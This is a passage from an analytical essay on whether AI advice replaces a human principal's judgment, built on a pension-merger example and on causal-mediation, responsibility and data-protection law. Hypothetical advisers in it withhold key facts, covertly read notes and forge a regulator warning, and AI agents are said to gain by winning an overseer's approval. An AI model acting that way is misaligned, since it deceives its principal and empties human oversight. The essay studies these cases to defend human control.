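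Halpern regards this sensitivity as a virtue. He describes a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. In the plain model, each is only part of a cause. If the modeller adds variables for whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both started the fire, the match and the lightning each become a full cause. Halpern thinks a modeller who includes the mechanism cares about it.

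That is a fair answer for the trustees. They want to know whether Mara decided, so whether she opened the file belongs in their model. It is less reassuring if the adviser's supplier builds the model, because the supplier could leave out that variable and get a more favorable verdict without saying anything false.

### Rival definitions

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of actual causation. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes the last two decades as a continuing cycle of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals.

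By Beckers's count, Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions of actual causation so far. In their recent work they start from a description that leaves open whether the supposed cause and its effect occurred, add the cause, and ask whether the effect follows. They present this as an alternative to asking what would have happened without the cause. Beckers proves that their 2025 definition always gives the same verdicts as one based on that question, and *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) reaches a similar result. *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) offers counterexamples to one of the seven, in which an event counts as a cause although no causal path connects it to the effect. A trustee could not use such a definition, because the trustee needs to find out whether Mara's assessment reached the decision at all.

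Another of Beckers's objections bears directly on advice. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Then a trainee surgeon saves the victim while a supervisor stands by to operate if she loses her nerve. The two cases have the same structure, and Beckers thinks it plausible that the trainee caused the outcome in both. But under the 2025 definition, the trainee's act is a cause only if the supervisor's readiness to step in was deviant, for instance because it violated a moral norm. Readiness to kill is deviant and readiness to operate is not, so the definition implies that the trainee surgeon did not cause the victim to survive.

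The fund pays Mara to be ready to find the flaw. By the same reasoning, the recommendation did not cause her to reject the merger. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prove replacement by showing that the advice was a cause, but the repaired criterion doesn't require the advice to be one. On the 2025 definition, as on Halpern's, her assessment is not a cause of the rejection, because it could have led to the rejection only if she had studied the file, and she never did.

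The criterion has a weakness under any of these definitions. When Mara rejects the merger after reading the report that left out the savings on fees, her assessment is plainly a cause of the decision, so by this criterion no replacement has occurred. The result would be the same even if the adviser had chosen every fact in the report to lead her to that conclusion, because the criterion doesn't depend on how she formed her assessment.

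## Tracing how the advice reached the decision

In the formula D(a) = f(a, J(a)), J is again the assessment Mara actually reaches, not the one she would have reached by opening the file. The advice a appears twice because it can change her decision by changing her assessment, and can also change it directly, whatever she has concluded. A second way to repair the without-advice test is to ask which of these routes the change took.

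Advice takes the reasons route when it changes a choice through the principal's own weighing of facts and arguments, and the compliance route when it changes a choice because the principal follows the recommendation without weighing the case. The advice reached Mara's decision by the reasons route when she was unhurried and by the compliance route when she was hurried. The without-advice test can't detect this difference.

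### Direct and indirect effects

Medical researchers often have to separate the different ways one thing affects another. In an example from 1976, doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes blood clots. But the pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't mixes the two effects, and could show little difference even if the pill itself did harm. Judea Pearl, Halpern's co-author on actual causation, retells the case and defines each kind of effect exactly in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

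Let X be the cause, x the value it takes, and x* a reference value to compare it with. Y is the outcome, and Z is whatever lies on the way from X to Y. Write Y(x) for the outcome if X is x, and E for the average over people. The total effect is

TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

The natural direct effect changes X from x* to x but leaves Z as it would have been under x*:

NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

The indirect effect leaves X at x* and gives Z the value it would have had under x:

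NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

For Mara, x is the report, x* is no advice and Z is her assessment. Y is 1 if she rejects the merger and 0 if she accepts it. The direct effect measures the compliance route, because she receives the recommendation while her assessment stays as it would have been without advice. The indirect effect measures the reasons route, because her assessment is what the report would have made it but she receives no recommendation.

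Courts already separate routes in this way. Pearl quotes an American ruling on employment discrimination in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An applicant's race or sex may also affect her chances through her qualifications, but the lawsuit is about the direct effect.

Pearl calls these effects natural because Z takes whatever value it would have had anyway. In a controlled direct effect, the researcher fixes Z at some level z for everyone:

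CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]

Natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, which works for her only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on her, because she would take no aspirin without the drug, which does nothing by itself. If the researcher gives her aspirin whether or not she is on the drug, the drug has a controlled direct effect. Some principals likewise follow a recommendation only if something in the file seems to support it, so a recommendation without a file does not change their decision.

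There may be more than two routes. The report may influence which pages Mara reads (P), the pages and the report's arguments shape her assessment, and her assessment and the recommendation fix her decision:

P = p(a)

J = j(a, P)

D = f(a, J)

For such cases Pearl defines a path-specific effect. A researcher chooses a set g of arrows in the diagram of causes. Along the arrows in g, each variable responds to x, and along all the others it responds as if X were still x*. Pearl writes M*g for the model altered in this way, and the effect of x through g is the total effect in that model:

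SEg(x, x*; Y) = TE(x, x*; Y) in M*g

To find how much the report changed Mara's decision only by steering her reading, we let a affect P and replace a with silence (∅) everywhere else. The effect is the difference between f(∅, j(∅, p(a))) and D(∅). This covers the case of an adviser that only tells her to begin with the pension debts.

### Four groups of trustees

Suppose a researcher recruits four hundred pension trustees, shows them all an outline of Mara's merger, and assigns a hundred at random to each of four groups. One group gets no advice, one gets the facts in the adviser's report, one gets only the recommendation to reject, and one gets both. These are invented results:

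| What the trustees receive | Share who reject the merger |
|---|---|
| No advice | 30% |
| The facts alone | 55% |
| The recommendation alone | 50% |
| The facts and the recommendation | 70% |

Together, the facts and the recommendation raise the share by 40 points. We assume for now that the facts act only by the reasons route and the recommendation only by the compliance route. If we count the facts first, they account for 25 points (from 30 to 55) and the recommendation for the other 15 (from 55 to 70). If we count the recommendation first, it accounts for 20 points (from 30 to 50) and the facts for the other 20 (from 50 to 70). Both calculations are correct, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either order.

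The shares depend on the order in which we count the facts and the recommendation, because either one is enough to make some trustees reject. If we assume that the advice never turns anyone towards accepting, all four results fit a group of 100 trustees in which 30 reject and 30 accept whatever they receive, 20 reject only if they have the facts, 15 reject only if they have the recommendation, and 5 reject if they have either. We credit those 5 to whichever part we count first.

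In Pearl's terms, the indirect effect is 25 and the natural direct effect is 20, which add up to 45 instead of 40. He proves that the total effect is always the indirect effect of going from x* to x minus the direct effect of going back from x to x*. Here, going back means taking the recommendation away from trustees who keep the facts, which lowers the share by 15 points, so the total is 25 − (−15) = 40. In a linear model, the direct effects of going forward and going back are equal and opposite, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Human decisions are rarely linear in this sense. For the trustees, subtracting the direct and indirect effects from the total leaves a remainder of 40 − 45 = −5. A similar remainder can arise within the indirect effect when it runs through several intermediate variables. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*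 (2026), a statistical paper on choosing treatments for individual patients, calls it the interaction effect and defines it as the indirect effect minus the sum of the effects through each variable.

The remainder is a net figure, so we can't tell from it how many trustees responded to both parts. The same percentages would appear if, in every hundred, 15 needed the facts, 10 needed the recommendation, 10 needed just one of the two, no matter which, and 5 needed both together. Whichever part we count second gets all the credit for those last 5. One could average the results of the two counting orders and credit the facts with 22.5 points, but nobody in the experiment corresponds to the half point.

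Experiments have begun to separate the routes by which advice reaches a decision. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI model which supplied facts without trying to persuade lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.62 points, while one that tried to persuade without evidence lowered it by 3.81. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied recommendations and reasons independently. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, they wrote four replies, combining two recommendations with two justifications, and kept a reply only if readers could usually identify both its recommendation and its justification. When asked which adviser they would consult, the 121 participants most often chose one that reasoned from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite decision. This result doesn't show what would have changed their decisions.

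### What counts as replacement now

To turn the routes into a test, we have to choose an order. For the question of who decides, it makes sense to count the facts first. A trustee who would have rejected on the facts alone has judged the merger, and a recommendation that agrees with her takes nothing away. The second repaired criterion is then:

*Advice replaces the principal's judgment if and only if the decision would have been different without the recommendation, with the principal's assessment kept as it actually was.*

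In symbols, the condition is D(a) ≠ f(∅, J(a)). A change made wholly through the facts no longer counts as replacement. When Mara learns about the life tables and concludes that she should reject, removing the recommendation doesn't change her decision, because she still has her conclusion. In the experiment, all 40 trustees whose decisions the advice changed would count as cases of replacement under the without-advice test, and 15 of them do under the new criterion.

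The criterion also gives the right result for the unread file. The recommendation led Mara to reject the merger, but it also led her to leave the file closed, so she was still leaning towards accepting. These two effects cancelled, much as the pill's effects could, so the without-advice test showed no effect. If we keep her assessment as it was that afternoon and remove only the recommendation, she accepts. The order matters here too. If we had counted the recommendation first, we would have imagined a Mara who had studied the file and concluded against the merger, and the recommendation would have seemed to make no difference.

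It is still a test of change, though, so it misses replacements where the principal's untested leaning happens to agree with the adviser. If Mara obeys every recommendation and always leans towards accepting, the 56 favourable reports in a hundred pass the test, because she would have accepted on her leaning alone. The criterion based on actual causes counts all hundred as replacements.

### An adviser that selects the facts

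The reasons route is only as good as the information the adviser supplies. The report Mara received left out the savings on fees. It made no recommendation for her to comply with, and she rejected the merger for reasons she could state to any trustee. Yet if an adviser had wanted the merger to fail, leaving out the savings would have worked about as well as ordering her to reject it.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They recognise that rational persuasion can also do harm when the person being persuaded lacks important information. For example, someone may be persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to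 one of the ingredients. The allergy need not have been hidden in that example, but an adviser can deliberately withhold such a fact.

The natural reply is to add a fifth group of trustees who get the complete file with no recommendation. Suppose 35% of them reject. The adviser's selection of facts would then account for 20 of the 25 points that the facts seemed to contribute, and the complete file for only 5. A trustee could describe that selection as a separate route from the advice to the decision and require that the decision not depend on it.

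This works if a complete file exists. The documents for a real merger may run to thousands of pages, more than anyone can read, so someone must select. An actuary would pick out the debts and a union representative the benefits. Calling one selection neutral means choosing another baseline, which raises the same difficulties as before. Still, leaving out the main argument for a merger is a gross fault on almost any baseline, and trustees could find it by asking a second reader what the report omits. The objection does show that the reasons route can't be sufficient for improvement, because advice can take that route and still leave the principal with very little to decide.

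### Deferring for good reasons

The analysis so far has counted the recommendation's effect as compliance, which is too simple. When an adviser that is right 80% of the time recommended rejecting, its record alone gave Mara good reason to reject, and it would be odd to say that she hadn't reasoned. The recommendation's effect of 15 or 20 points in the experiment may include many trustees who reasoned this way.

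The best reply distinguishes two things that people call deferring. Mara may treat the recommendation as evidence about the merger, add it to what she already believes, and act on the result. The recommendation has then changed J by the reasons route. Alternatively, she may decide to follow the adviser on mergers, perhaps for excellent reasons, and form no view about this one. In that case she reasoned about whether to follow the adviser, and the adviser settled the merger. That is still replacement, though she chose it and it may well be wise.

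Using the recommendation as evidence and resolving to follow it can lead to different choices when Mara has strong views of her own. Suppose she is 90% sure the merger is sound before the report arrives, because she has worked with the larger fund for years. An unfavourable report lowers that probability to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so accepting is still the better choice. If she uses the recommendation as evidence, she overrules it whenever she was more than 80% sure beforehand, so here she accepts. She rejects the merger if she has resolved to follow the adviser. An auditor who had seen only mergers she was unsure about could not tell which she was doing.

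Changing the adviser's record separates reasoned deference from blind obedience. If the researcher tells some trustees that the adviser is right only 55% of the time, those who followed it for its accuracy should stop, and anyone who continues is obeying for some other reason. But this doesn't show who decided the merger, because someone who sensibly chose to follow a good adviser will also stop when it turns out to be bad.

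Trustees can also defer to the adviser on facts. Most trustees in the facts group couldn't check the life tables and would have taken the adviser's word for them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) raises a related doubt about AI chatbots that talk people out of false beliefs, since it is unclear how much of the change comes from relying on the chatbot and how much from learning to judge for oneself. This kind of trust is less of a problem for Mara's purposes. Everyone takes most facts from others, and although she takes the gap in the pension debts from her actuary, she still has to decide how much it matters.

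### The climber

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the other man's fall, and the same desire and belief would have explained it if he had let go on purpose, but he did not.

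Advice can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Mara reads about the life tables, sees that the fund could be ruined, and panics. Her hand jerks and confirms the refusal on her screen. The facts changed her assessment and her assessment produced the rejection, so the diagram shows only the reasons route, even though she never chose to reject. A less dramatic version is probably common. A tired trustee works through forty pages of facts and feels that any merger needing so much explanation must be trouble. The facts moved her, but only through their length, and some of the 25 points may come from people like her.

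One reply is to require an arrow from J to D and also that the decision respond to what the assessment contains. If Mara was weighing the pension gap, she would have accepted had it been trivial, but if she panicked at the words "life tables" or was tired by page thirty, her decision would still have been to reject. A researcher could test this by varying the size of the gap and keeping the length of the report constant. This requirement handles the tired trustee and most cases anyone is likely to meet.

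It doesn't deal with all of them. A philosopher can still describe a panic that sets in exactly when the gap is large enough to justify rejecting. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if the agent is to perform it for those reasons. A causal diagram can't settle the matter alone, because it shows which things affect which but doesn't show what it takes for someone to act on a reason. Trustees can accept this limit because they can ask Mara why she rejected the merger, and a person whose hand slipped will usually say so.

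### Does compliance bypass reason?

Klenk finds that bypassing reason is both too wide and too narrow a criterion for when advice replaces judgment, though it would be simpler than the diagrams. The criterion is too wide because it also covers sensible shortcuts and trust in a credible source. Someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger may, without deliberating, pick the one she has heard of, and she will often be right because large cities tend to be better known. Prompting her to use that shortcut need not manipulate her. The criterion is too narrow because peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason.

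An adviser could put peer pressure on Mara by mentioning that every other fund in the region has turned down a merger of this kind, and that she would look foolish as the only fund head who hadn't. She would think it over carefully, decide that she can't risk looking foolish, and reject the merger. Her reason would be involved at every step, and the adviser would never have made a recommendation.

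A defender of the two routes can answer that they are meant to show who judged the merger, not to identify manipulation. A principal who innocently takes a credible source's word for what to do has let the source judge it. The peer pressure case requires a narrower definition of the reasons route, as weighing facts and arguments that bear on the decision. Mara's embarrassment has no bearing on whether the merger is good for pensioners, so her decision took a third route, neither reasons nor compliance. Pearl's method can handle this because it allows any number of paths, but someone has to draw them, and not everyone will agree on which reasons are relevant. Mara's embarrassment could be relevant, for example, because a fund's reputation matters to its members and depends partly on the reputation of its head.

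El-Sayed and colleagues report a useful distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it by stirring up emotions or desires the person is aware of. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same conversation. The wording of advice also doesn't show whether it worked through reason. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a friendly exchange.

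The draft European rules that El-Sayed and colleagues quote combine a condition about the route with the without-advice test. They would ban AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if the technique also causes the person to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and significant harm results or is likely. The ban therefore has the same blind spot as the without-advice test. If a court found that a deceived customer would have signed anyway, as the judge found of Christine Williams, the ban would not apply.

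### Routes in the design of AI systems

Some AI researchers have tried to build the distinction into the training of AI systems, so that a system has nothing to gain from the wrong route. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers ordinarily train an agent to maximise its reward by whatever means work. Farquhar and colleagues instead train it to maximise only the effect its actions have on the reward through paths that avoid the delicate part. They score an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

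They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. When it scores the short path, it supposes that the person is still there, so it sees no gain from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it will use the short path, because it is indifferent only to moving the person as a means to its reward.

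A second test simulated a service that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and an ordinarily trained system gradually made their tastes more predictable. Treating tastes as delicate slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

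An adviser could be trained along the same lines, with the principal's trust treated as the delicate part. It would then gain nothing by making Mara more willing to obey, but could still gain by informing her. However, the same report can do both. Suppose a report last month taught Mara to look at life tables, which sharpens her judgment of this merger and also raises her trust in the adviser. To isolate the first effect, a researcher would need Mara to have learned the lesson when she judges the merger but not when she decides how far to trust the adviser, and no experiment can arrange that. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, although simulations and extra assumptions sometimes can.

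Later work has extended the idea and exposed its weak points. In *Human Control* (2023), an older proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown becomes a special case. Under that proposal, the system prepares for a possible instruction to shut down but plans as if its actions could not affect whether the instruction comes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it is trying to maximise. If designers cut the path, the agent may still cause the outcome but can't intend it. Shrivastava and Kawakami pursue a related goal in statistics in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026). They look for the option with the best direct effect, so that a doctor could compare treatments without crediting them for benefits that come about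 through a fever.

Critics have mostly objected to the diagrams. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that it is often unclear which variables and arrows to draw, and that people's beliefs and preferences can't be cleanly separated. They also doubt the simplest default, which holds a person's state fixed at its starting point, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better. In their later paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues show that optimising for a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot.

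Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later developed a different method in *MONA*. They reward an agent only for the immediate result of each step and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will prove. An adviser trained this way would have no incentive to spend months building up Mara's trust to exploit it later. However, the paper's analysis of incentives shows that the agent can still gain by making the human who approves a step think well of it. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), identifies the main difficulty in one such setting as obtaining approval that reflects "genuine user value" and not mere engagement. If Mara is the overseer, the adviser's reward depends on her approval, and she can approve a report without weighing it.

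## Asking instead whether the outcome depends on the principal

The without-advice test checks whether Mara's decision changes when the advice is removed. The reverse test keeps the adviser in place and changes Mara's judgment instead. Under this test, the principal decided if and only if the outcome would have been different had she judged otherwise. People want an obedient system so that a human's judgment governs what happens, and the reverse test checks directly whether it does.

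Write O(J) for the outcome that would follow if Mara's own judgment of the case came out as J, with the same adviser and the same papers. As in the model of the unread file, J covers a judgment she would have reached but never did. If J′ is the opposite judgment, the condition is

O(J) ≠ O(J′)

"Judged otherwise" does not mean "instructed otherwise". If Mara had told the obedient system to accept the merger, it would have accepted, both in the case of the file she never opened and in the case of the report she discussed with her actuary. Obedience guarantees that the outcome depends on her instruction, but not that her instruction depends on her judgment.

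### Where the two tests disagree

Mara rejects the merger in all four of these versions, which have come up before.

| Version | If there had been no advice | If Mara had judged otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the warning about the life tables | Accepts | Accepts |
| She reads only the word "reject" | Accepts | Rejects |
| She signs the file unread | Rejects | Rejects |
| The adviser predicts her choice and recommends it | Rejects | Accepts |

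Under both tests, the adviser decides for Mara when she is hurried, and decides nothing when it only guesses what she would do. The tests disagree when she weighs the warning, because the outcome then depends on both the advice and her judgment. The adviser fails the without-advice test, but Mara counts as the decider under the reverse test. The results are reversed for the unread file, where the outcome depends on neither. The adviser passes the without-advice test there, although Mara's judgment did not affect the outcome.

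This is possible because dependence isn't divided between two parties. If a lamp has two switches wired in series and both are on, turning off either one puts it out. If they are wired in parallel, turning off just one leaves the lamp lit. So a trustee who learns that the rejection depended on the advice still doesn't know whether it also depended on Mara.

In both cases where the tests disagree, the reverse test gives the better answer. It is the "but for" version of the actual-cause criterion, checking whether the outcome would have been different but for Mara's judgment. A trustee can apply it without choosing among philosophers' definitions of an actual cause. It has the same weakness as that criterion, since it ignores how the adviser's choice of facts shaped her judgment.

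### Success, luck and decisiveness

Brian Barry's split between luck (getting what you want without trying) and decisiveness (what trying adds) has so far measured how far the adviser swayed Mara. It is more revealing when applied to her. In his 1980 essay "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", Barry called the sum of the two success, the probability of getting what you want if you try:

success = luck + decisiveness

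Suppose the trustees order the obedient system to carry out the adviser's recommendation on every merger, whatever Mara thinks. She still reads each file and forms a view. If she and the adviser are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of mergers. Her success is 0.82, all of it is luck, and her decisiveness is zero. Now suppose the supplier retrains the adviser on her past decisions until it recommends exactly what she favours. Her success rises to 1, but her decisiveness is still zero. If the trustees asked her whether she was content with the fund's decisions, she would say yes, and they would learn about her success but not her decisiveness.

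Suppose next that the trustees restore her authority. The obedient system does what she tells it, and follows the original adviser when she is silent. Her success is 1, because she can always get what she favours. Her luck is still 0.82, so her decisiveness is only 0.18, even though she has complete control. It is this low because Barry compared trying with doing nothing, and when Mara does nothing a good adviser usually produces what she would have chosen. The reverse test compares her judgment with the opposite judgment, and by that comparison all hundred outcomes depend on her. Barry's figure measures how much her effort adds to the results she wants, so it falls as the adviser improves, even if she keeps all her authority.

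### Measuring the human's share

Mara's decisiveness is hard to calculate from the fund's records, because they seldom show what would have happened had she done nothing. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University proposed a measure that, for a simple adviser, needs only the recommendations and the decisions that followed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

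H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, for someone who knows Y. Let X be the human's choice of action and Y the machine's output. The human's share of responsibility is then

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. If the machine's output always fixes what the human does, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the human acts independently of the machine, the share is 1. The full model conditions on everything the automated part has measured, inferred and selected, and the formula above is its simplest case.

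Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not. Targets make up 20% of the objects. The operator has some information that the machine lacks and can override it in either direction. When the machine separates targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator, an operator who makes the best use of the available information still has a share below 20%. When the machine is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, her share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, since a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that she has much effect on what happens.

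Disagreement about values raises the operator's share. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is less than 10% when they weigh mistakes alike, but can reach 40% or 50% when they weigh them very differently. By the same logic, Mara would have more reason to overrule an excellent adviser if its designers cared more about fees than she does.

The calculation for a fund is short. Suppose the adviser recommends rejecting half of all mergers, and Mara follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it recommends. Then H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit and H(X, Y) is 1.469 bits, so

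Resp = (1.469 − 1) / 1 ≈ 0.47

Someone who departs from the advice one time in ten has a share of nearly half because nobody can tell from a recommendation whether she will overrule it. Knowing the recommendation therefore removes only about half of the uncertainty about what she will do. With the earlier merger figures, where 44% of the reports are unfavourable, the share is also 47%. If she follows the adviser 99% of the time, the share drops to 8%.

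The figure doesn't depend on why Mara overrules the adviser.

| Mara's habit | Decisions that match the advice | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every recommendation unread | 100% | 0% |
| Weighs every report and always agrees | 100% | 0% |
| Overrules one in ten because she has found a flaw | 90% | 47% |
| Overrules one in ten by rolling a die | 90% | 47% |
| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |

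So random overrides score well, but they lose money. With the report that is right 80% of the time, following it earns the fund 4 million on average, and doing the opposite loses 2 million. If Mara overrides one recommendation in ten at random, she raises her share from 0 to 47% and lowers the expected gain to 3.4 million. A fund that set its managers a target for their share would therefore reward mistakes. People can also keep too large a share without a target. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people sorted cases with an automatic classifier's help. Douer and Meyer's model predicted people's actual shares well, except that those who were bad at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so kept a larger share than was good for their results.

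Well-founded agreement, however, scores zero. If Mara weighs every report and finds the adviser right, she gets the same score as if she never read one. Douer and Meyer define the share as the human's *unique* contribution, so their formula credits the machine with whatever the two have in common. If we reverse the roles, the adviser's unique contribution, H(Y | X) / H(Y), is also zero, because Mara and the adviser share all of the information.

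The measure is more defensible as a tool for designers. They can learn from a low share that the operator will have little effect, though she may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer want an average over future cases, so they set aside an existing measure for single decisions, which gives someone a responsibility of 1/(N + 1). Here N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make her contribution decisive. When Mara weighs the warning, N = 0 and she scores 1. If we apply this measure to her judgment of the unread file, N = 1, because she would study the papers and decide on them if the recommendation were removed. She then scores one half, even though she never made that judgment.

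### An adviser that never had to step in

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, in which case he makes sure that Jones does what he wants. Jones decides for his own reasons to perform the action, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought him just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

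An adviser could be in Black's position. Suppose it wants Mara to reject the merger and can read her notes as she types them. If the notes showed her starting to favour accepting, it would send a forged warning from the pensions regulator, which she would certainly obey. She works through the papers, finds the old life tables, decides that the debts outweigh the savings and rejects the merger, so the adviser never sends the warning.

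Under the reverse test, Mara did not decide, because had she judged otherwise, the forged warning would have arrived and she would still have chosen to reject. But she read the papers, reached a conclusion and acted on it without any contribution from the adviser. The without-advice test gives the right answer here, since she would have made the same choice had the adviser not existed.

The case is the unread file turned round. There the recommendation was at work and Mara's judgment was the backup, whereas here her judgment is at work and the adviser is the backup. Let I = 1 if the adviser intervenes. Then

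I = 1 − J

O = J or I

with J = 1 and I = 0 in fact. Changing J to 0 makes I = 1, so O stays at 1. If we hold I at its actual value of 0 and change J, then O becomes 0. Her judgment is therefore an actual cause of the rejection by Halpern's definition, and the criterion from the discussion of preemption counts the decision as hers.

David Widerker, Robert Kane and others have argued that Frankfurt's story can't be told consistently. Black needs a sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something settled it before Jones made it, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open choice will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The same problem arises for an adviser that reads half-written notes. The adviser could avoid it by waiting until Mara had definitely concluded that she should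 accept, then replacing her instruction before it reached the obedient system. She could then have judged otherwise, but she couldn't have changed the outcome.

That dispute matters a great deal for free will but much less for the fund. The trustees are only trying to establish whether Mara's conclusion produced the rejection, not whether she could have reached a different one. Her conclusion produced the rejection in every version where the adviser stays idle.

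If Mara and the adviser disagree on 18 of every hundred mergers, the adviser steps in on those 18 and Mara decides the other 82. The outcome is always what the adviser wants, so her share under ResQu is zero, although she made most of the decisions. The trustees should get rid of such an adviser, but they would be wrong to tell the members that Mara had never decided anything.

### A veto that nobody uses

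In another version of the case, the obedient system carries out the adviser's recommendation at five o'clock unless Mara objects, and in three years she has never objected. Supporters of human oversight often take such a veto as proof of control, because she could have stopped any of the mergers. Douer and Meyer's model gives this view some support, since the operator's share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or proceeds unless she stops it. But Mara's power to object shows only that the outcome depends on her instruction, which it always does.

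She may have studied every file before five and agreed with the adviser each time. If she had disagreed about any of them, she would have objected, so by the reverse test she decided them all, even though she approved them by staying silent.

Alternatively, she may have stopped opening the files in the first month. If so, the outcome would have been the same even if she would have judged the papers differently, because she wasn't judging them at all. The adviser decided, even though she could have used her veto.

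The adviser may also have learned what she objects to and stopped recommending it. If she had stricter views on pension debts, it would have recommended rejecting more mergers, so what the fund does depends on her standards even on days when she reads nothing. She is like the godfather whose henchmen act on his wishes before he speaks. Under the reverse test, this counts in her favour, which seems right as a claim about power. But as with the patient and the predictor, her values play a part without her judging the case. She didn't weigh any of the mergers, and she wouldn't notice if the adviser misread her standards in a particular one.

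In all three situations, the fund's log would show hundreds of recommendations and no objections, and ResQu would give zero. Telling the situations apart requires knowing what Mara did between receiving a recommendation and five o'clock.

### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

Regulators have had to deal with reviewers who never object. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right protects the person the decision concerns, not the person who signs it, and it does not cover a merger between funds. But suppose Mara also rules on members' disability pension claims, with the adviser recommending whether to pay. If a human decides these claims, the right does not apply, so firms have a reason to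 put a human signature at the end of the process.

Under guidelines that the European data-protection authorities finalized in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Authority alone would give the reviewer only a veto, but requiring actual influence on the result brings the guidelines closer to the reverse test.

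In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score can count as a decision when a human makes the final one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets, adding that its customers made the actual decisions. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, points out that a bank employee did make the final decision. The court nevertheless held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient, and the Court of Justice reasoned that a score with such a "determining role" was already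 a decision about the applicant.

Under this reasoning, the applicant doesn't have to show that the bank would have lent to her without the score. The court looked at what happens to people with low scores in general. This approach protects them well, but it can't distinguish a bank that obeys the score from one that treats it as strong evidence and weighs it properly, just as a count of changed decisions couldn't distinguish the two Maras with the good adviser. The court was also concerned that, without the ruling, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

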